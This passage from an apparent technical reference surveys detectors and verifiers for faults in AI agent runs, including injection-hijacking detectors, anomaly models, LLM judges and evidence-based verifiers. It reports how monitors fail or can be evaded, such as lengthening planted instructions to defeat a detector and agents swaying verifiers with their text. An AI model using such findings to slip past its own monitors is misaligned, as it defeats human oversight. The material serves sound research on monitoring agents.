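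Eleven failures are too few for a reliable estimate, and the monitor's baseline came from runs at a less random setting. Dubey's paper is also a single-author preprint, and larger models may fail in other ways. But the argument for learned detectors is largely about unanticipated faults that arise naturally, so this small test is more relevant to it than the table is.

### Learning from manufactured faults

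An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from the code. If it has only ever practised on good plans, it should reconstruct good plans well and strange ones badly, and the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, combined this idea with a test of whether a plan suits its task. One part of the network turns the task into 128 numbers. Another reads the agent's steps in order, turns them into 128 numbers as well, and reconstructs the steps from them. Training minimises

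L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive term is small when a task's numbers are closer to those of its own plan than to those of other tasks' plans. The reconstruction term is small when the network can rebuild the sequence. In an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, the F1 score was 0.82 with only the contrastive term, 0.75 with only the reconstruction term, and 0.92 with both. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged runs that are anomalous) and is high only if both are high.

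Advani trained the network on 5,752 good plans. GPT-5 created most of the anomalies in the main test by inserting one to three invalid steps into good plans. In one example, a plan for changing a customer's phone services, the inserted step was "Search for new applications to download". The network's F1 score was 0.88 on one source of plans and 0.94 on the other. Standard anomaly detectors that averaged a plan's steps scored at most 0.69, because one odd step barely changes an average.

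The training plans were all good, but Advani chose the threshold using a validation set with anomalies that GPT-5 had produced in the same way. The threshold was therefore partly fitted to the kinds of invalid step that GPT-5 produces, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity. Tests on two outside collections partly address this risk. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 recorded attacks and 92% of 184 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. However, neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard's F1 also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, because a code of fixed size has to represent more steps.

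Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model directly on manufactured faults. They started with successful runs, changed one step and had a language model continue from the mistake. Since they knew which step they had changed, they could label it without human effort. The changes introduced errors that made the task fail, redundant steps such as loops, or cases where the agent carried on although the task was impossible or already complete. Pairing each altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the label for the faulty step 94.5% of the time.

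TrajAD, a four-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on this data, reached an average F1 of 81.8% over the normal and anomalous classes, compared with 70.4% for the best of four models without this fine-tuning. The difference was much larger when the model also had to find the fault. TrajAD named the exact step and described the problem acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while none of the other models did so in more than 9.1%.

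To test whether TrajAD generalizes, Liu and colleagues trained it without any tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Average F1 was 83.1%, almost as high as when training included such tasks, but the rate at which TrajAD located faults exactly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This is good evidence that the detector transfers to new tasks, but weaker evidence that it transfers to new faults, because the researchers used the same three recipes to produce the faults in the omitted tasks. TrajAD needed a list of faults too, though a less precise one than a set of formal rules.

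### Detectors on unfamiliar data

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested five detectors of agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in a tool result. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, and applied them to recorded runs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. All five had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance level. The same types of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task wasn't impossible.

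Abbasi and colleagues' explanation is that the detectors had learned how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift, the word fragment "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones, for reasons unrelated to hijacking. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacker's instructions occurred in almost every compromised run and no harmless one. They tested only their own detectors and one reimplementation, so Trajectory Guard and TrajAD may transfer better. But they also audited eleven published evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, and six had no test on a second benchmark or source.

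New tools also weakened detection by a recurrent network that read the sequence of tool names. Its AUROC was 0.936 when all the tools were familiar and 0.674 when none were. A simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, and it was already better than the network when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. Randomly hiding some tool names during training raised the network's score with no familiar tools to 0.794. Several detectors relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker could exploit. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%, though Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether agents would still obey the longer instructions.

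One detector did work on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge from Meta, reads the user's request and the agent's actions and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It achieved an AUROC of 0.93 on the AgentDojo runs with each of two language models. Meta had evaluated the judge's prompt on AgentDojo, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that general knowledge about language and tasks helps more against unfamiliar attacks than statistics from a few thousand runs.

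### Missing specifications and the meaning of text

People who think learned detectors are indispensable usually have one of five cases in mind:

- No specification exists.
- The fault lies in what a piece of text means.
- The agent drifts slowly.
- Parts that work separately interact in a way nobody foresaw.
- Someone needs a warning before the agent breaks any rule.

People who say that no specification exists usually mean that the agent's requirements aren't precise enough for a program to check. The agent must have some requirements, or nothing it did could be a fault. For example, the clerk's request to pay this week's invoices implies that the agent shouldn't also renegotiate the suppliers' contracts, but nobody would think to write that down. AlignmentCheck uses implied limits like this one, and its result on AgentDojo is the best evidence that learned detectors are indispensable.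 The result supports LLM judges much more than anomaly detectors, which have no access to what the clerk wanted and can only detect that renegotiation is new.

If renegotiation requires a special tool, the company can prevent it by giving the agent a list of permitted tools that leaves that one out. If the agent can renegotiate by email, and needs email for its ordinary work, the company still has to judge what the emails say.

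Deterministic checks are also least useful for judging the meaning of text. The fault in the invoice agent's misleading report lies in what the clerk will conclude from it, so some kind of judgement seems necessary to detect it. Numerical monitors are poor at this. Dubey's monitor flagged only 4% of the ATBench runs with inaccurate information, and those runs contained false statements. The faults that Dubey injected did not include reports that were literally true but misleading. LLM judges at least work with the text itself. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) states that they recognise broader kinds of suspicious behaviour than predefined rules do, but that they cost more, take longer and raise more false alarms. Their broader recognition is a reason to expect them to do better on misleading reports, though it doesn't measure how often they catch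 one.

### Slow drift

Dubey's results are most discouraging for slow drift, which seems ideally suited to a learned detector because no step breaks a rule and the fault exists only in the pattern, which such detectors are designed to find. The monitor detected most abrupt goal changes, and an LLM judge detected all 21 of the injected goal changes Dubey gave it, but every monitor that relied on how surprising individual steps were missed slow drift. Only a measure of the run's consistency with its own earlier part detected it, and only weakly.

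This happens because the monitor predicts each step from the ones before it. If the invoice agent takes slightly longer on each invoice than on the previous one, the recent steps always predict the next one well, so z stays small. The running sum was meant to solve this by adding up small surprises, but it only adds up surprises larger than k. Lowering k would make the monitor more sensitive to drift, but healthy runs would also accumulate larger sums, which would raise the threshold.

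Regular recalibration could make matters worse. A company that refits its monitor every month on recent runs will train it to classify last month's delays as normal. A fixed baseline avoids this, but legitimate changes, such as a busier season or a new supplier, then look more and more anomalous.

A simple statistic might do better than either. The average number of days between an invoice's arrival and its payment would reveal the invoice agent's drift within a few weeks, and a limit on that average is a deterministic check. Defenders of learned detectors can fairly reply that someone must first think to measure payment delay, and that the agent could have drifted in some other way. Rules do have this gap, but Dubey's results give little reason to believe that current monitors fill it.

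### Interactions between parts

Unforeseen interactions do happen. Wang and colleagues found content-filter crashes in which each component had arguably done its job, and probably no one would have written a rule against that sequence of events beforehand.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can diagnose problems at the boundaries between components. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications in which several agents pass work to each other and call tools. The researchers injected ten types of fault, including slow tools, corrupted results, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and safety checks that let through a request they should have blocked. They also ran every input without a fault. The runs produced 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones, and the researchers removed all signs of the injection from them.

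Five language models with no special training then had to name the type of fault and the component responsible. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%.

Some faults were much harder to identify than others. When a tool returned an error, every model had the right answer among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 traces. When someone had bypassed a safety check, no model did so in more than one of 25, and the models usually concluded that the run had no fault. That conclusion was understandable, because a forged approval looks just like a real one to anyone who doesn't know which requests the policy forbids.

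Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the fault-free run of the same input for comparison. For one model, this raised recognition of oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with bypassed safety checks, and recognition of corrupted tool results got slightly worse. Knowing what is normal evidently helps a detector recognise deviations in size or duration, but it needs the policy itself to recognise a breach of policy.

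The models might be more useful as alarms than these figures suggest, because identifying which of ten faults occurred is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Two of the models correctly recognised 22 and 24 of the 25 clean runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested no detectors trained for the task. But they had chosen all ten faults themselves, and several left signs that a simple program could find. For example, a looping agent made at least three identical calls, and the input listed how often each call was repeated, yet no model recognised more than 12 of the 25 loops. Unforeseen interactions are still a good reason to want detectors that go beyond rules, but this benchmark doesn't show that language models can fill that role.

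### Warning before the agent breaks a rule

The evidence that learned detectors are indispensable is stronger for early warning. A rule that requires approval for payments can flag a fault only once the agent pays without approval, whereas a learned detector can use signs that a run is going badly to forecast a fault before the agent breaks any rule.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a classifier to make such forecasts. Training requires a record of whether each past run succeeded, but no labels for individual steps. The researchers use these outcomes to label each partial run by whether it ended in failure within a chosen number of further steps, such as three. A recurrent network uses the steps so far to estimate the probability of such a failure. An alarm goes off when the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set using successful runs so that about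 10% of them would trigger it.

They tested the classifier on four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service and work at a computer terminal, with runs from 39 language models. Averaged over warning distances, it detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one customer-service run, an agent had to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It called a tool that wasn't available and repeated the same repairs without changing the network mode from 2G. The classifier raised its first alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

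Huang and colleagues compared this classifier with older methods, including three that look for anomalies in system logs. Two of the anomaly detectors, DeepLog and LogBERT, found between 8% and 56% of the failures. The other methods found most failures on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended. A language model that judged partial runs without training for the task also did much worse than the classifier. The older methods worked with less detailed descriptions of the steps, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it suggests that knowing which past runs failed is more useful for forecasting than knowing which were unusual.

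Labels based on outcomes can mislead a classifier. A run that fails at step 20 may have been sound until step 12, but these labels treat its opening steps as signs of failure too. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by locating the first serious error that the agent never corrected and counting only what follows as the path to failure.

The other weakness is that a run can succeed even when the agent behaves badly. Huang and colleagues wrote five formal rules for an online shop and found that 21 of 265 successful runs broke at least one. A classifier that learns from outcomes treats those runs as good examples. It would not learn that anything was wrong with the €850 payment, since the supplier got the right amount and the manager approved it in the end.

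It is also unknown how well the method works on new tasks and new agents, and Abbasi and colleagues' results make it unwise to assume that its performance carries over. Some failures also leave no time for a warning. When Dubey tested the healthy-run monitor on AFTraj-2K, another group's collection of agent runs, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault's onset. The monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures, even though it ranked the runs fairly well.

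Early warning is still the case where a learned detector does something a rule can't easily do. Someone could write a rule against repeating a phone repair, but probably only after seeing a run like the one that failed. This is compatible with the view that only a repeatable check establishes a fault, because an alarm at step 13 is a prediction, not a finding that the agent has already broken anything.

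### An outlier without an explanation

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised the best-known objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper about detecting intruders in computer networks. An outlier shows the person on duty that some activity differs from the past, but not what went wrong or whether anything did. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at finding something new, which is what anomaly detection requires.

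The objection applies to agents. Suppose the invoice agent's monitor reports a running sum of 3.2. Either the supplier who wrote in Portuguese or a payment to a stranger could have caused it. A reviewer has to read the trace to find out which, and needs to know the company's rules to recognise the fault.

One reply is to build detectors that give more than a score. Dubey's monitor can at least show whether content, certainty or actions caused the alarm. TrajAD names a step, though it gets both the step and the problem right only about half the time. Huang and colleagues turn the events their classifier has learned into a small state diagram that shows where a failed run diverged from a successful one. In the phone example, someone still had to check the recorded actions to find that the agent had left the network mode unchanged.

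Another reply is to have a language model interpret the alarms. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) cites LogRAG, in which a language model reassesses log entries that a separate detector has flagged as anomalous. A language model can at least recognise Portuguese, but the evidence for a fault then depends on the model's judgement of the entry instead of the anomaly score. A reader who distrusts language models as judges will not find the combination more convincing. Hommes accepts this when he separates finding what is different from deciding whether it is wrong.

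Sommer and Paxson recommended ways to use machine learning rather than abandon it. According to lecture slides from Stanford, these include narrowing the system's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, and giving analysts extra information so they can inspect alarms faster. TrajAD and PrefixGuard both classify, as recommended, but this requires examples of failure.

The most interesting recommendation is to use machine learning to discover which features matter, then build detectors from those features without learning. Learning is still indispensable for finding faults that nobody had thought of, but the finished detector is a rule that anyone can read. This approach would also have prevented one of the mistakes in Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, because nobody who saw "2026" listed among the signs that there was no fault would have made it a rule.

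## The view that detectors should find faults and checks should confirm them

The demand for repeatable checks and the case for learned detectors conflict only if one method has to both find suspected faults and establish that they happened. These are different tasks and can have different standards. A company that searches a thousand runs of its invoice agent for trouble wants to miss as little as possible and can accept some false leads, but an accusation against the vendor has to hold up even if the vendor distrusts it. A third view is therefore that learned detectors should be used for the search, because they can react to behaviour that nobody wrote a rule against, and checks should be used to establish which suspicions are true.

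This division makes sense because a suspected fault is usually easier to test than to find. Searching a long trace means considering every step and every requirement. Once a judge has cited steps 14 and 19 as evidence of the unapproved €850 payment, a tester needs only those two steps and one rule, however the judge found them. If a detector gives only an anomaly score, a person or a model must first read the run and come up with a similarly specific claim to test.

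Some systems already treat the search for faults as a separate task. In *Insights Generator* (2026), a "scout" agent typically samples 50 to 200 traces to form hypotheses about what goes wrong in them, including steps an agent should have taken but didn't. The scout has instructions to favour breadth and not to validate any single hypothesis deeply. *MANTA* (2026) describes a program that scans traces for fixed warning signs, such as repeated failing tool calls. It treats a match as a visible risk, which doesn't imply that the final answer is wrong. The program is deterministic, so rules can be used to find possible faults as well as to confirm them.

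### From a suspicion to a verdict

Sauron, a verifier that researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona present in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, applies the same division to single runs. It grades a run against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. It works like this:

1. A small language model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and summarises the run. The summary guides the search but can't serve as evidence.
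2. For each group, a language model called the investigator queries the trace and the end state. Each query returns a limited amount of material, such as one event or one stored value.
3. When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits a claim together with an evidence type, such as "order of two events", and a location in the record.
4. A verifier fetches the material at that location and rejects the claim if it finds none. If the claim states an exact fact of a kind that a program can test, a program compares it with the material. Any other claim goes to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the fetched passage and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim.
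5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and a last step accepts it only if verified claims support it. Otherwise the proposal goes back with a reason.
6. Each accepted verdict gets a receipt that lists the claims behind it and their locations.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One of the 30 criteria requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data that the agent retrieved. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data, so Sauron marks the criterion unmet. Another criterion requires the agent to check the user's Chase bank account before reporting the total, and only the trace can show whether it did. The investigator also claims that the agent emailed the report, but the verifier rejects this claim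 because it can't retrieve the cited source.

Sauron's programs test whether the agent called a tool, which of two events came first, what value the end state holds, and whether a file exists. They don't test what a tool result contains, so the isolated model has to judge even the claim that the account data showed $1,832.48. But a person with the receipt can look up both amounts without any model, which may matter more to the vendor and the company than how Sauron reached its verdict.

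### How well Sauron did

The main test used 2,586 criteria and 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent. Two people graded every criterion independently and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet.

The researchers scored verifiers by F1, treating an unmet criterion as the thing to detect. With P for precision and R for the detection rate, the formula is

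F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the 1,000 invoice runs in the table at the start, 72 of 117 flags were right, so P is 0.62. With a detection rate of 0.72, F1 is 0.66. Simple accuracy would be 93%, mostly because it counts the 855 sound runs that the checks correctly did not flag, easy cases that F1 ignores.

With the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest rival. Sauron made 65 mistakes and Gandalf made 121. Gandalf had no access to the trace, which probably explains part of the gap. On the 411 criteria about how the agent worked, Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90.

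The second test used the 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. The researchers had made the faulty versions by, for example, deleting a tool call or changing a stored value so that it contradicted the agent's report. Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With the full trace, Gandalf's figures were 74% and 7%, and an LLM judge's were 84% and 13%. Access to the trace is therefore not enough to explain Sauron's results.

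Sauron did worst on faults of order, where the researchers had moved a tool call to after the agent's final reply. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.69 for these faults and at least 0.90 for every other kind. The LLM judge with the full trace scored 1.00. Order is among the easiest things for a program to test, so Sauron's mistakes probably arose in what the investigator claimed or concluded.

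These experiments tested Sauron's ability to confirm faults more than its ability to find them, because each altered run came with one criterion aimed at the planted fault. A third test on 148 real runs was closer to a search, because the criteria named only 21 broad categories of error. On research questions, Sauron located 73% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 44% with the right category. On software repairs, it located 43%, and only 10% with the right category. Sauron still beat both rivals on every measure, but it missed more than half of the marked errors in software repairs, and later checks can't confirm errors that the detector missed.

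### Letting an analyser decide

Research on program analysis offers a more direct test of what should make the final decision. Static analysers examine code without running it and warn of possible errors, but many of their warnings are false alarms. Dismissing a warning means asserting that no possible execution triggers the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, which dismisses false alarms about Android drivers, the software that lets the operating system control hardware. A precise analyser called Eva can prove that a small piece of code is safe, but running it on the whole operating system is impractical. In EVIDENT, a language model writes a small program called a harness that supplies the context of the suspicious code. Eva then determines whether the error can occur in that context.

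One real bug shows why the model's judgement isn't enough. A driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. After the check, the driver copies the 64-bit number into a 32-bit variable. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 in the smaller variable, so the loop writes past the end of the array. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier LLM filter and human reviewers had missed the bug.

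A model that builds a harness could make the same mistake by assuming the input lies between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly prove the harness safe while the driver stayed vulnerable. EVIDENT therefore lets numerical inputs take every value their type allows. It also checks that the harness hasn't narrowed them afterwards, and that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and hasn't skipped part of the reported path. If the model can't repair a harness that fails these checks, the warning stays open.

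Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings: 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.5.

| Who made the final decision | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Eva, in EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| The model, given EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results | 98 | 4 |
| The model, in an earlier filter called BugLens | 127 | 14 |
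| The model, in the coding agent Codex | 124 | 18 |
| The model, in Codex with orders to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in what made the final decision. When the model made it, it dismissed slightly fewer false alarms and missed four real bugs. It missed three because it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and the fourth because it overruled an alarm from Eva.

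EVIDENT's overall accuracy was 71%, below the 73% to 76.5% of the other complete systems, because it left more false alarms for people to read. Accepting more false alarms is worthwhile only if dismissing a real bug is considerably worse than reviewing a false alarm, as it plausibly is for an operating system. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from the same warning tool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a harness could hide a bug in ways their checks don't cover.

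In a similar arrangement for the invoice agent, a language model would match each approval to its invoice, including replies such as "fine, go ahead". A temporal rule would then check whether the approval came before the payment. The model could still get the matching wrong, much as the monitor on the STAC attacks mistook the agent's own call to a "confirm" tool for an approval. But the matching would be on record, and the vendor could dispute it line by line. Not every requirement will fit this arrangement, because some, such as "report honestly", lack the exact meaning that C code has.

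### When a model does the confirming

Sauron's results complicate the idea that checks should confirm faults. The researchers switched off or replaced parts of the system and measured the effect on 860 verdicts. F1 fell by 0.03 when they removed the isolated model's check of claims, but barely changed when they replaced the mechanical comparisons with that same model. The gain from verifying claims therefore came from a language model's judgement, which people who require repeatable checks refuse to accept as evidence.

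He and colleagues found the opposite. Their program caught far more planted faults than the LLM judges did. But the judges had to find the decisive comparison among many figures in research tables, and mechanical comparison is most useful when there is a lot to compare. Most of Sauron's exact claims needed one value or one pair of events, and there weren't many of them.

The isolated model has an easier task than a judge that reads a whole run. It checks one claim against one passage, without the investigator's arguments. However, Sauron uses the same language model for the investigator and the isolated check, so both may misread a passage in the same way. The researchers also warn that an agent could mislead these checks by writing text to sway the verifier, and they didn't test Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

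Splitting a suspicion into claims can at least shrink the part that needs judgement. The suspicion that the invoice agent's report is misleading involves three claims: the clerk asked for three invoices to be paid, the agent never requested approval for the €430 one, and the report's wording would lead the clerk to think that nothing was outstanding. Nobody will dispute the first, and a program can settle the second from a complete list of tool calls. Only the third needs a reader to judge it, but it is the claim that makes the report misleading, so the finding is no stronger than that judgement.

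Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the requirements mean, which verified evidence can't settle. The researchers reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron and the human graders differed, and in 62 the dispute was about how to read the criterion. One criterion asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent's report gave "May 22" without the year. The graders accepted this, but Sauron didn't. In another case, Sauron accepted two payments of $1,470 and $570 where the criterion asked for a stated total of $2,040, but the graders didn't. A receipt helps in such cases by showing that both sides agree on the facts, so they can focus on how to read the criterion.

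### Suspicions that nothing confirms

Suppose a learned detector flags the invoice agent because it has become unusually fussy about paperwork. The suspicion of slow drift is correct, but every query is permitted and no existing check can confirm the drift. If the company acts only on confirmed faults, the drift continues and the detector has made no difference. This is the most serious drawback of the third view, and it affects the same faults that made learned detectors attractive.

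A partial remedy is to keep such suspicions open. EVIDENT does this with warnings that Eva can't rule out, but with GPT-5.5, people still had to inspect 98 of the 200 warnings, including 58 false alarms. A company with many agents could accumulate open suspicions faster than people could inspect them.

Open suspicions can also lead to new checks. The reviewer who suspects drift might set a limit on the average payment delay, which would confirm later cases. But someone has to follow up the suspicion before there is proof, so the company has to let unconfirmed suspicions justify some actions, such as reading more runs.

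In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that judges whether agents that operate phones and computers have completed their tasks, and that can decline to decide. It marks a requirement as met only if it finds evidence such as a saved file or a database record. It can use the agent's own statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but never as sufficient evidence. It marks a requirement as unmet only if separate inspections refute that it was met, and it marks all other requirements as unknown.

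On a set of Android tasks, this verifier decided 82% of runs and agreed with the benchmark's official evaluator on 95.1% of those. A judge that looked at screenshots decided every run and agreed on 78.4%. Declining hard cases raises a verifier's agreement rate, but agreement was still 90.5% when Sun and colleagues counted each abstention as a verdict of failure. The 18% of runs that the verifier left undecided still need another method or a human reader.

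### The burden of proof

Sauron cannot abstain. If its budget runs out before it can decide a criterion, it marks the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. The researchers call this the conservative default. It puts the burden of proof on the agent, so an agent that did everything right can still fail a criterion because the verifier's budget ran out. This was rare, accounting for only two of the 65 disagreements.

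Whether a default verdict of "unmet" counts against the agent depends on the criterion's wording. It does when the criterion is "the manager approved every payment before the agent made it". Some rubrics describe bad behaviour, as in "the agent made a payment without approval", and the same default then clears the agent. Two companies with the same rule and the same incomplete trace could reach opposite results because one wrote its rule as a prohibition.

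EVIDENT also resolves doubt against its subject, because it never dismisses a warning without a proof. But an open warning means only that someone should look, while an unmet criterion could become a penalty in training or an entry in a complaint to the vendor. Sauron's note about missing evidence preserves the difference if whoever uses the verdict reads the note.

Missing evidence is especially hard to handle when the suspected fault is an omission. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) concerns a monitor that collects events from several machines and must give a verdict by a deadline. A machine can keep working and recording events while a blocked connection stops them from reaching the monitor. A definite verdict therefore requires proof that the monitor has every relevant event. Without that proof, the verdict should be "inconclusive". In the invoice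 case, we can't conclude that the approval server's messages reached the trace just because the server is running normally.

No single default for doubtful cases suits every use of a verdict. When the verdict serves as a reward, the risk of reward hacking is a good reason to withhold credit in doubtful cases. But if the same default were used to decide whether a vendor is at fault, the vendor would be blamed for gaps in the company's records. It is better to record "met", "unmet" and "unresolved" separately and set a rule for unresolved cases for each use.

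### What a label should state

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) propose that anyone who reports a detector's label should also report the evidence for it, whether the detector's question applied to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any human corrections, while preserving the original label. The rules in their own experiment show why the proposal covers rules as well as learned detectors.

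In one experiment, eight language models worked on arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. One detector counted a result as verified only if the agent sent the same calculation to the calculator again. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6 without repeating the call and got the right answer. The label "not verified" was correct by the detector's definition, but a reader who saw only the label might conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator.

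The detector more often made the opposite mistake, crediting the agent with checking it hadn't done. One of the researchers reviewed 81 of its labels and found 14 wrong, 12 of them for this reason. In one example, the agent was stuck in a loop and kept repeating a call. The reviewer and the detector agreed on 83% of the labels, but most runs contained no checking, so they could often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other reviewers who hadn't seen the labels agreed with each other no better. Part of the problem is therefore that "checking" wasn't defined well enough for people to recognise it consistently.

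A detector's test can also fail to apply. Another detector checked whether the agent had used the faulty result by looking for the wrong number or the right one later in the run. If neither appeared, the result was undecided. This happened in 12 of 17 cases for one model, and a better version of the detector reduced that number to two. An undecided result can therefore come from a weak detector as well as from an uninformative run.

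Runs that end early also distort results. One model got 83.1% of its problems right, but 95.3% of those it finished, because 79 runs hit a limit on the number of steps and 49 stopped without an answer. In a chemistry test, a fault in the software serving another model ended many of its runs. Its score on tasks with reliable tools was 52% with those runs included and 97% without them. Similarly, if the server crashes after the invoice agent makes two payments, a check for missing approval requests will flag the €430 invoice even though the agent never had the chance to submit it.

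Adeniji and colleagues show mistakes that this extra information would expose, but they didn't test whether readers who receive it judge runs more accurately. Most of the information is easy to supply because the detector or the surrounding software already has it. Deciding whether the question applied is harder and sometimes needs a person.

### Matching evidence to decisions

Other systems already rank evidence by strength. *AgentBetta* (2026) uses deterministic checks where they exist and otherwise allows a fixed outside evaluator, under a procedure declared in advance. *Veritas* (2026), which generates programs to verify agents' work, requires them to judge by the end state whenever it can show whether the agent met a requirement. Dialogue can't override the end state, because the record of an agent's own words and actions is the easiest evidence to fake. In one customer-service task,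 a verifier written without this rule accepted a conversation in which the agent asked for a customer's identity details. The *Veritas* verifier required the database record that a real identity check leaves.

A decision needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Partnership on AI argues that the need for failure detection grows with the stakes of an agent's actions, how hard they are to reverse, and the agent's freedom, such as memory across sessions or a free choice of tools. Responses to a suspected fault also have stakes, so briefly holding a large payment needs weaker evidence than blaming someone.

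The following table is this reference's own synthesis. A "flag" is a score or suspicion without a testable claim. A "located claim" names a requirement and the relevant places in the record. A "confirmed claim" is a located claim that has passed a deterministic check or, where the fault depends on meaning, a review by people who didn't raise the suspicion.

| Decision | Low stakes, easy to reverse | High stakes or hard to reverse | If the evidence stays unresolved |
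|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a run | Flag, when reviewers have time | Flag, with priority over other work | Keep the suspicion open |
| Stop an action | Confirmed claim, since people can correct the action later | Flag for a short hold; confirmed claim to cancel | Ask a person before the hold ends |
| Reward or penalise in training | Located claim that a separate model has checked | Confirmed claim, with human review of a sample | Give no reward and no penalty |
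| Assign responsibility | Located claim with a receipt, open to dispute | Confirmed claim, with evidence that the record is complete and the rule applied | Make no finding of fault |

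## What replaying a run proves

A receipt is useful because another person can go over the evidence again, and people often call this "replaying" the run. The word covers three procedures that prove different things:

- **Re-execution** gives the agent the same task again, with a live model and usually live tools.
- **Recorded-response replay** runs the agent's code again, but each time the code calls the model or a tool, it gets the response stored in the record.
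- **Re-checking** leaves the agent alone and applies a check to the stored trace again.

| | Held fixed | May vary | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The task, instructions and settings | The model's output, the tools' responses and the outside world | The agent can behave this way again under similar conditions | The behaviour doesn't always recur |
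| Recorded-response replay | The code, the starting state and all recorded responses | Timing and other details that don't affect the result | The code turns these responses into the recorded actions | The code has changed, or the record lacks an input |
| Re-checking | The trace and the rule | The software that applies the rule | The verdict follows from the trace and the rule | The trace or rule has changed, or a program has a bug |

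Suppose the vendor gives the invoice agent the emailed account number in ten new runs, and the agent consults the register every time. This shows that the fault is probably uncommon, but the original €1,200 payment still happened. If the agent instead paid the emailed account in nine of the ten runs, the company would have good evidence that the agent tends to make this mistake, but it would still need the original record to prove the original fault.

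### Why the same settings can give different output

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software running the model uses the scores to pick one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, a seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to pick.

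Neither setting guarantees that the model will compute the same scores in every run. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model's scores come from billions of such operations, whose order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen. The model then continues from a different text, and the rest of the run can be very different.

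A provider may also update a model without changing its name, and tools can respond differently from one run to the next. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran teams of agents on web tasks at temperature zero. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but refused it in a later one for exceeding a rate limit. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

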